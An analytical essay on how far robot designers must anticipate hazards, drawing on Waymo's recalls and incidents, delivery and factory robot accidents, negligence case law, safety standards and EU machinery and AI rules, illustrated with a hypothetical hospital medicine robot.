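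The table sorts the cases by whether ordinary drivers know the hazard, whether Waymo could have foreseen the failure, and whether something similar had already happened to its cars. The third column contains judgements, and the fourth can include only incidents that became public.

| Case | Do drivers know the hazard? | Could Waymo have foreseen the failure? | Had it happened before? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
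| Chains and gates, 2022–24 | Yes | Yes, and its staff had identified it | Yes, repeatedly | Software fix |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Probably, by testing each release | Not in this form | Software fix, apparently incomplete |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Yes | The dark lights, yes; the flood of requests, with more thought | Cars had blocked emergency crews before | Software and procedures |
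| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Restriction |
| Hidden police officer, May 2026 | Yes | Probably | None reported | Software fix |
| Freeway construction, April–May 2026 | Yes | Yes, an engineer had named the hazard | By May, yes | Restriction, then software fix |
| Closed freeway lanes, October–November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restriction |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Many in California do | Yes, in general terms | None reported | Restriction |

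Every hazard in the table existed before the robot did, unlike the drug that made patients sensitive to slow flashing. The designers could have compiled most of the list by spending a few hours with experienced drivers. Nobody can list everything a robot will meet, but that does not explain these failures.

Waymo's designers had thought about school buses, dark traffic signals, deep water and freeway construction, and had written software for them. But they misjudged whether the software would work, or how it would behave in combination with something else. Anticipating a hazard therefore requires designers at least to think of it and to find out how the robot will respond to it. The second task was much harder for Waymo.

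Waymo's cars had eight incidents in construction zones in just over five weeks. At about half a million trips a week, that is roughly one for every 330,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, since many trips never use a freeway, but a few weeks of ordinary test driving in June could still have missed a failure this rare. However, a firm can also set out cones on a closed track in all the patterns that road crews use, and after the incident with seven cars on 18 May, Waymo knew at least one pattern that defeated its software. The July version of the recall paper lists the software changes but not the tests Waymo ran on them, so readers cannot tell whether those tests were poor or whether the autumn closures differed in some way that good tests would also have missed.

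Each recurrence also changes the designer's position. In April Waymo could say that it had studied construction zones and believed its cars could handle them. By October, 13 of its cars had entered them, and it had made two sets of changes, one of which had already proved inadequate. A reasonable designer would then trust the next fix less, and either return to freeways more slowly or keep the cars well away from known roadworks. Waymo had tried something like keeping them away when it improved how it identified planned closures, but evidently not well enough.

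A restriction is cruder than a fix, but it can work before anyone understands the fault. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. Passengers, however, get longer journeys or take a car with a human driver instead. Whether that makes them less safe depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers overall.

### Fewer serious crashes than human drivers

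Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

Waymo's researchers have published the method behind earlier figures of this kind. They count the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and divide them by the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. For human drivers, they use police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They then adjust for Waymo driving more in busy districts. For less serious crashes, they also adjust for the many that people never report. Their peer-reviewed 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers.

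Outsiders have checked parts of this. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had the 2025 paper peer-reviewed, though all its authors worked for Waymo. In a study written with Waymo staff, the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. That analysis is independent evidence of improvement, but it doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers. The reduction is large enough that errors in the adjustments are unlikely to explain all of it, and it is reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do.

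The evidence is weaker on deaths and on freeway driving. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, told Baron in November 2025 that Waymo had not driven enough miles to say that it causes fewer deaths. It had then driven about 100 million miles, a distance over which human drivers in the US average only a little over one death. Koopman added that results at low speeds don't necessarily predict results at high speeds, and that Waymo's past figures may not predict its future ones because it often changes its software. The school-bus failures, which began with a new software release, support this last point.

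Even if the 95% figure is exactly right, it does not settle whether Waymo should have anticipated the closed lanes. A duty to take care depends on what somebody knew about a particular danger and what it would have taken to guard against it, which an average over thousands of situations does not show. A surgeon whose patients die half as often as other surgeons' patients is still at fault for leaving a swab inside one of them, because counting swabs is easy and everyone knows why it matters.

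The benefits and the new risks also fall on different people. Waymo prevents many crashes because its software does not drink, text or get tired, and everyone on the road benefits. When a car drives between traffic cones, the road workers behind them bear most of the new danger. It would be odd to tell an injured worker that the company had done enough by protecting other people.

A fault in shared software can also affect many cars at once, as it did on 18 May, whereas one driver's misreading of a row of cones does not cause other drivers to make the same mistake. This is a reason to hold the company to a higher standard than any single driver.

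If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers overall, regulators have a good reason to respond to a failure by restricting only the part that fails, as California did. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses. This comparison helps a firm decide how urgent a defect is, but frequent violations by people are a poor reason for a designer to let a machine break the same law.

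In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California, after she climbed out of a car in a line of stopped traffic. Her injuries were minor. The Waymo car had been travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Waymo said that it braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. If so, the software braked better than a person would have, but that comparison doesn't settle whether the car should already have been going more slowly outside a school while parents were dropping off children. NHTSA is examining that question.

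### Delivery, factory and warehouse robots

No other robots have a public record comparable to Waymo's. Most of what is known about other robots' failures comes from videos, news reports and fire services, but the cases look similar to Waymo's.

In September 2025 a widely shared video showed a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, until the two collided. People in wheelchairs and on scooters use pavements every day, and they have less room to get round an obstacle than people on foot. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, had a similar problem in October 2019 while crossing a street in her wheelchair. A robot made by Starship Technologies blocked the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement, and the lights changed while she was still in the road. The university paused the robots'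 trial.

The robot in Pittsburgh was standing still, which is usually the safest thing a robot can do. Its designers may have thought carefully about collisions but much less about the robot trapping someone. But after Ackerman published her account, any firm that put robots on pavements could have read it. The development risks defence already holds makers to all the knowledge accessible at the time, and it seems fair to apply the same standard to blame.

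In November 2023 an industrial robot at a vegetable-sorting plant in South Korea killed a robotics company worker who was checking its sensor. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, seized him and crushed him against a conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that it had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. Factories usually fence off such machines, but somebody has to go inside the fence to repair them. Engineers have known about this danger at least since 1979, when a robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan.

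Ocado, a British online grocer, runs warehouses where hundreds of robots move along a grid above the goods, away from customers, children and weather. In July 2021 three of the robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, near London, and started a fire. A fire that began in a robot had also destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover in 2019, but an electrical fault caused it rather than a collision. A closed environment removes many outside surprises, but each robot must still deal with the others, and the designer who put them there is well placed to study how they interact.

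### What incident records leave out

These cases are a biased sample, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and has a reason to report it. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation because of media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025), although Waymo's monitoring had found a case some weeks earlier. Police, parents and school districts pay attention to cars that pass school buses. But if a delivery robot makes a blind person step into the road, there may be no record, because its maker, unlike carmakers, has no federal duty to report such an event.

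Records are also more likely to include failures that outsiders can recognise, such as a car in the wrong lane. It took continence nurses and hospital figures to connect Boddington's drinks robot with falls on a ward, and a real robot with similar effects might never appear in any list of incidents. The familiar hazards in the table may therefore partly reflect who was watching, and subtle or novel harms may be more common than the record suggests.

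The most important omission is of dangers that designers foresaw and dealt with properly, because nothing happens and nobody files a paper about it. This omission has the opposite effect, making every designer look less far-sighted than they were. Of the hazards that Kreitmann listed in 2025, construction and police activity later led to a recall and a ban. None of the recalls described here concerned motorcyclists between lanes, animals or crashed vehicles. Waymo's engineers may have prepared for those very well, or its cars may not yet have met enough of them. A count of failures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

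The public rarely learns about the situations that robots handled well. Waymo disclosed that its cars had crossed 7,000 dark traffic lights in San Francisco only because it was explaining a failure. Firms could provide more of this evidence by publishing their lists of hazards, with the tests for each, before a launch and later reporting how often their robots met each hazard and how the robots responded. Outsiders could then see whether each failure involved a hazard on the list.

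## How much anticipation can be required of a designer

A published list of hazards would show what a firm had foreseen, but not whether it should have foreseen more. Judging that requires a standard that does not depend on what any one firm foresaw. Courts have long applied such a standard to carelessness of every kind. Engineers have methods that help designers meet it, although most of these suit a factory better than a place that keeps changing.

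Suppose the hospital's medicine robot begins work on a single ward. The maker's engineers measure the corridor, test the robot there for a month and approve it. The corridor is 2.4 metres wide, its doors are solid, and visitors are never there during the robot's morning and evening rounds. Over the next year, without telling the maker, the hospital replaces the doors with glass ones, moves visiting hours to overlap with the evening round, and starts keeping patients in beds along one wall because the ward is full.

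### What a competent designer would have foreseen

In a negligence claim, a court compares the designer with an ordinarily competent member of the same profession. It considers whether that person would have foreseen the danger, then weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. The club could foresee this, because batsmen had hit balls into the road about six times in thirty years, but the House of Lords held that a reasonable club could ignore so small a risk. A few months earlier, in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, the Lords had ruled for a garage worker who had only one good eye and lost it to a splinter of metal. His employer should have given him goggles, even if it did not have to give them to everyone, because the same accident would do him far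 more harm. Hospital patients are in a similar position, since a bump that would bruise a nurse can break an elderly patient's hip.

The American judge Learned Hand set out a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was away. Under his formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

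Suppose one hospital in five installs glass doors on a robot's route while the robot is in service. In those hospitals, a robot that cannot detect glass has a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone, and the average injury costs £100,000. The probability of injury (P) is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004, and multiplying it by the average loss (L) gives £400 per robot. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass because sound bounces off it, might cost £150. That is less than £400, so a maker that leaves it out is negligent. If the sensor cost £1,000, the maker could leave it out but would still have to consider cheaper precautions, such as asking hospitals to stick opaque film on glass doors at the height of the robot's scanner.

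Nobody knows these figures exactly, and judges seldom do the calculation, but the formula explains why no fixed number of hazards considered or months of testing is enough for every robot. Designers must look further ahead when the harm would be grave or the precaution is cheap. They also cannot rely on matching their rivals' precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tug owners supplied them.

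British safety law can require precautions that Hand's formula would not. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires those who design equipment for use at work to make it safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a miner's death, courts have read such wording to mean that people may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. On that reading, the law might require the £1,000 sensor.

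Neither test helps with a danger nobody knows about. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men sued after a spinal anaesthetic left them paralysed in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which seemed to have seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The men lost because nobody realised then that this could happen. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", but added that by 1954 it would be negligent not to know of the danger. The seizure caused by the flashing lamp is a similar case.

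Courts also do not require designers to foresee an accident in detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in an explosion. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the workmen who left the lamps unattended could have expected a child to get burned, which was enough for liability. By the same reasoning, a designer who knows that the robot's scanner cannot detect some obstacles cannot be excused because they did not know about a particular glass door. But a general expectation that something will go wrong is not enough to make the designer liable.

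A designer who skips a test is not liable in negligence unless somebody gets hurt, but professional ethics still applies. The main American engineering code, for example, requires engineers to hold public safety paramount whether or not an accident follows. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, extend responsibility over the robot's whole life, from design to recycling. They want firms to assess misuse and abuse, and reflection on future events to begin at the design stage and continue. They set no limit on the effort this takes, and without one the duty could never be met. The law provides a limit by comparing risk with cost.

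### Listing hazards and stating limits

The usual starting point is ISO 12100 (2010), the general standard for machine safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The designer first sets out the machine's limits, which cover its uses, its users, the space it needs and how long it will last. The designer then identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not. The designer repeats this process after each change. The analysis must include *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means uses the designer did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. On the ward, examples include children trying to ride the robot and someone hanging a coat over its scanner.

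ISO 12100 also ranks the remedies. Designers should first remove the hazard if they can, then add guards or other protection, and rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. This order suits changing surroundings because a slow robot stays slow when the corridor changes. A warning in the manual works only if the staff have read it, and a ward's staff may turn over within a few years.

The method assumes that the designer can describe the robot's workplace well enough to list its hazards. A competent team would list crowds of visitors and glass doors, which are common in hospitals. It might well miss a hazard that depends on how the hospital runs, such as beds in a corridor that the plans show as empty.

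An operational design domain deals with this by stating the conditions under which the robot should work. For this robot, it might require a dry, level floor, at least two metres of free width, no unmarked glass and no patients in beds along the route. The maker then has to test the robot only under those conditions, but somebody must notice when they no longer hold. The robot can measure the free width itself, but it cannot determine from a bed's outline whether the bed is waiting for a porter or holds a patient on oxygen who will be there all night.

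A maker could also define the domain so narrowly that nearly every accident happens outside it. If the maker knows that full hospitals put beds in corridors, forbidding this in the manual protects the maker more than the patients. The limit is fair if the hospital can realistically keep to it, or if the robot stops operating when the hospital does not.

### Failures in a robot that works as designed

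Traditional safety engineering looks for parts that break, but a laser scanner in working order can miss a glass door because its light passes through the glass. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers dangers of this kind, which come from the limits of a design that is working normally. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. Engineers try to reduce the known dangers by redesign and the unknown dangers by searching for them.

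The standard does not formally apply to a hospital robot, but its designers can still use its method. They can start by listing what the laser scanner fails to detect, including glass, mirrors, very dark cloth and anything above or below the beam, instead of what the corridor contains. This list is much shorter than a list of everything a hospital might buy, and it would have led the team to consider glass doors even if they had never seen one on a ward.

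After this search, engineers test the robot in many situations and argue that the remaining unknown dangers are acceptably rare. This assumes that future situations will resemble the tests, but a changed ward may not. The search also concentrates on what the robot perceives and does. If the scanner detects every bed correctly and the robot stops for each one as designed, the engineers may find nothing wrong, even though the stopped robot is in the way.

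A *safety case* brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. UL 4600 (2020), an American standard for autonomous products, requires one. The main claim might be that the robot will not injure anyone in the corridor. Narrower claims support it, for example that the robot detects every door, and test results support those. A safety case is useful when a ward changes because its assumptions are in writing. If one of them is "all doors are solid", anyone who reads the case after the building work can see which part no longer holds.

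But people who write a safety case may look only for reasons to believe it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A month of trouble-free tests on one ward could easily encourage the same assumption.

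### Fallbacks and monitoring

All these methods leave some situations out, so the robot needs a fallback. At a seminar in 2023, the roboticist Michael Milford argued that robots need to "know when they don't know". In his summary, printed in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, he claims that a slightly less accurate robot that recognises its own uncertainty will often be far better than one that does not. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one robot mishandles 1% of its trips and never detects its mistakes, while another mishandles 3% but detects 29 out of every 30 mistakes and calls a nurse. At 200 trips a day, the more accurate robot makes two undetected mistakes daily. The other makes one about every five days and calls a nurse nearly six times a day.

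A fallback works only if the robot notices the problem, responds safely, and gets help. These conditions mostly hold during visiting hours. The robot detects people easily, it can wait or follow them slowly, and the worst result is usually a late delivery. If any medicines are urgent, the robot should call someone to collect them.

The beds are a different case. A bed one metre wide leaves 1.4 metres of corridor. If the 0.6-metre-wide robot stops beside it, 0.8 metres remain, which is too narrow for another bed. A patient who needs to reach intensive care is then stuck behind a robot that is doing what its designers regarded as safe. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that a robot still affects the space around it when it is switched off. A better fallback would send the robot back to an alcove, and staff should be able to push it aside by hand if it cannot move.

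Monitoring can reveal what the other methods missed if the change shows up in the robot's data. Suppose the robot used to stop twice per trip, and in the week the beds arrived it began to stop nine times. The maker would not know why, but could phone to find out and then change the route or send an update. However, monitoring cannot prevent the first accident, and it misses harm that the robot does not record, such as the falls among patients whom the drinks robot had helped. Updates can also introduce new faults, as Waymo found with school buses.

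### Who should have dealt with each change

The designer should have foreseen the glass doors. They are common, the scanner is well known to have trouble detecting glass, and the remedy is cheap. The solid doors in this ward on the day of the survey don't excuse the designer, because the robot was going to stay for years. If the robot hits a glass door, the designer is at fault, though the hospital may share the blame if it ignored a clear request to mark the glass.

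The fallback should handle the new visiting hours. A designer could not predict when the hospital would change them or to what, but could easily predict that people would sometimes crowd the corridor. If the robot can cope safely with a crowd at any hour, it does not need the timetable. The hospital should not have to tell the maker each time more people use a corridor.

The hospital must tell the maker about the beds, because its managers decided to put them there and knew how long they would stay, and the maker had no way to learn this in advance. But the hospital can fairly be blamed for not reporting them only if the maker had told it that this change mattered. A request to report "any relevant change" is too vague for a busy ward manager. A short list would work better, perhaps patients sleeping on the route, building work, new floor coverings and changes to the fire plan, along with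 a named person at the maker who will reply within a day.

Even so, a competent designer should expect staff in a crowded hospital to forget to report added beds, because they put beds in corridors when they are busiest and have no time to fill in a form. The robot should therefore stay out of any corridor that has become too narrow for a bed to pass the robot, and the maker should check the robot's data for unexplained stops. These precautions are needed even when the hospital has a duty to report changes.

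### What EU law requires before and after sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) makes several of these methods legal duties. This Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The first printing gave the date as 14 January, as does a summary by the Cypriot labour inspectorate in Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*. The regulation would normally cover the medicine robot, but not ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules.

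Before sale, the maker must carry out a risk assessment much like the one in ISO 12100. The robot must be safe in its intended use and in conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen", and the maker must consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". For a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must also include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of that behaviour. This duty is fairly narrow because it leaves out hazards that become foreseeable only after sale and, read literally, hazards from changes in behaviour that the maker did not intend.

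Other rules partly fill that gap by limiting what the machine can do. Its control system must block any change to its settings or rules, including one the machine learns, if the change could create a dangerous situation. It must also keep a self-evolving machine within its "defined task and movement space". Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article, gives the example of a robot mower that may not decide to mow the pavement too. But a robot that stays within this space can still meet changed conditions, as when the medicine robot's corridor is full of beds.

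Driverless mobile robots must either stay in an enclosed zone or carry devices to detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. A robot that cannot detect glass doors would have trouble meeting the detection requirement. Where relevant, a human supervisor must receive alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations, and the robot must not run if this supervision is switched off. The instructions must describe the areas where the robot is meant to travel and work, which amounts to a simple operational design domain. If current technology cannot achieve one of the safety objectives, the maker must approach it "as far as possible".

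It is unclear how many robots count as self-evolving because, according to the testing firm Intertek (2025), the regulation does not define the term. It might cover only machines that keep learning after sale, or also those whose training ended beforehand. The definition matters because machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions are on a list for stricter assessment, and the Cypriot inspectorate notes that makers of very high-risk machines can no longer self-certify. Industry bodies asked for a delay in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), partly because they feared that people would interpret some provisions differently, but the starting date has not changed.

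The maker's duties are weaker after sale. It must test samples of its machines if the risks warrant it, and keep a register of complaints if necessary. If it has reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and tell the authorities if the machine is dangerous. The authorities must also act against a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

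The hospital can also take on the maker's duties. According to the Cypriot inspectorate, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine counts as its manufacturer and must certify it again. A modification is substantial only if the maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for new protection of certain kinds. Bolting a tall drug cabinet onto the robot could count if it made the robot likely to tip over. Putting beds in the corridor would not count, because the definition concerns changes to the machine, although the beds may be more dangerous than the cabinet.

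### The AI Act's monitoring duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is stricter about what happens after sale, at least on paper. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. For the medicine robot's provider, Article 72 would have meant looking for patterns such as the extra stops, as well as answering complaints.

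In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed how they apply to robots. The main requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as software that ranks emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Where these rules apply directly, systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Using such a system in new places does not end this exemption.

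Machinery has moved to a separate part of the act, so most of the act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. A robot sold in the spring of 2027 will at first come under the Machinery Regulation's looser duties. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them, but warns that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

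This change leaves out the hospital's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over. The list includes Articles 72 and 73 but not Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and warn the provider of risks. The maker will have to monitor the robot, but unless the Commission or a member state adds something similar to Article 26, the hospital's duty to tell the maker about the beds will depend mainly on their contract and on general safety law.

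### Standards for service and humanoid robots

Standards fill in details that laws leave open, but none quite fits a robot in a hospital corridor. ISO 3691-4 (2023) covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses and leaves the additional hazards of public areas to other standards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. The closest match is ISO 13482 (2014), which covers personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that help people walk. ISO has been working on a new edition for service robots in general. A designer who follows the 2014 edition can show that the robot meets a recognised level of safety, but cannot learn from it what a particular hospital will do with its corridor.

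Humanoid robots raise a more basic problem, because many of them have to keep balancing. A wheeled robot stops when its power is cut, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person who cut the power. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act quickly "without creating additional risks", which is hard to achieve with a machine that needs power to stand. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that balance actively, and a study group of the engineering association IEEE called for better ways to classify humanoids and measure their stability. Until designers have a safe fallback for humanoids that lose power, they have a good reason to keep them away from frail patients, however well the robots do their tasks.

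### Whether the duty ends at release

The traditional view is that a designer's work is finished when the product leaves the factory. Matthias's account of the operating manual rests on this view, since responsibility passes to the operator along with control. The view has practical advantages, because the maker can calculate its costs, the buyer knows who is in charge, and a small firm does not have to monitor its robots in many different buildings for decades after selling them.

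This view depends on the maker really losing control. A maker that receives data from its robots every day and can change their software overnight still has control, and the EU's new product liability rules already treat the ability to update a product as control. *Roe* still limits the duty to foresee to what people could know at the time, which here means at release. But a duty to monitor the robots and act on any problems found can continue as long as the maker can do both. Makers could fairly limit this duty by announcing when support will end, so that hospitals know when to retire the robot, provided they don't encourage hospitals to keep using it after that.

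Incidents make the duty more demanding because they raise the estimate of P in Hand's formula. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a year, and its designers reasonably expect one injury in ten million trips. At £100,000 per injury, the expected loss is £10,000 a year, so they need not adopt a precaution that costs £50,000 a year. If three people are then injured in the first year, the best estimate of the expected annual loss rises to nearer £300,000, and the designers must adopt the precaution. The new estimate is rough, since three injuries could partly be bad luck, but it would have to be six times too high for the precaution not to be required.

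One objection is that this punishes firms that monitor their robots well, because each problem they discover adds to their duties, so a firm might prefer not to look. The competent-designer standard removes most of the advantage of not looking, because it holds a firm responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew. But a court can apply the standard only if somebody can work out afterwards what monitoring would have shown. This is a good reason to make monitoring and incident reports compulsory, and to share the reports with other makers, who would otherwise learn of a problem only through an accident of their own.

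Hindsight also makes it harder to judge what a designer should have anticipated, because after an accident a single odd entry among thousands in a log can look like an obvious warning. A fair judge would ask how many similar entries led to nothing, and whether a competent engineer would have picked this one out. By the third accident of the same kind, as with Waymo's closed lanes, the designer has a much weaker excuse for missing the warning.

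### Whether to release the robot at all

Designers arguably should not release a robot if they know less about its use than the Nimrod's engineers, who knew what the aircraft was for, and cannot say what it will encounter. People in the corridor have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and many are too ill to get out of its way.

Taken strictly, this would rule out every machine that works among the public, including the trolleys the robot replaces. It is more reasonable to require designers to limit either the environment or the harm. The maker of the ward robot cannot fence off the corridor, but it can limit the harm by keeping the robot slow, light and easy to push aside. If designers can do neither, as with a heavy, fast robot in a crowd, they should release the robot only in a small, closely supervised trial.

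The maker could also release the robot in stages, starting with one ward and then moving to ten wards in different hospitals, and decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion. Approval for the first ward should not carry over to the others without a check of their corridors. The maker would find many problems this way while few people are at risk, but would not learn what happens when thousands of robots are in use.

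The main argument against caution is that delaying robots that are safer than people also leads to deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving with 20% fewer deaths, they would save about 800 people a year, so a two-year delay would lead to about 1,600 more deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which victims would have been saved. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, modelled the effects of such a delay in 2017. In most of the futures they considered, allowing cars only 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

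This is a strong argument against demanding perfection. But it requires good evidence that the robots are safer, and in 2025 Koopman thought that even Waymo did not yet have such evidence for deaths. The models also assume that cars keep improving after release and that early accidents do not set the technology back. Uber suspended its road tests after the Tempe crash and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

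The argument also doesn't excuse leaving out a precaution that would cause little delay. A maker that saves many lives by releasing its cars this year could usually have run one more test, or kept the cars off one type of road, and saved nearly as many. The only things that count against a particular safeguard are its own drawbacks, including any lives lost while the maker adds it.

Delaying the medicine robot costs little because the robot mainly saves porters' time. If the maker spends another month fitting a sensor that detects glass, the hospital pays porters for another month. But if the ward were so short of staff that patients were missing doses, the hospital would have a reason to accept the robot sooner, with a person walking beside it until the sensor arrived.
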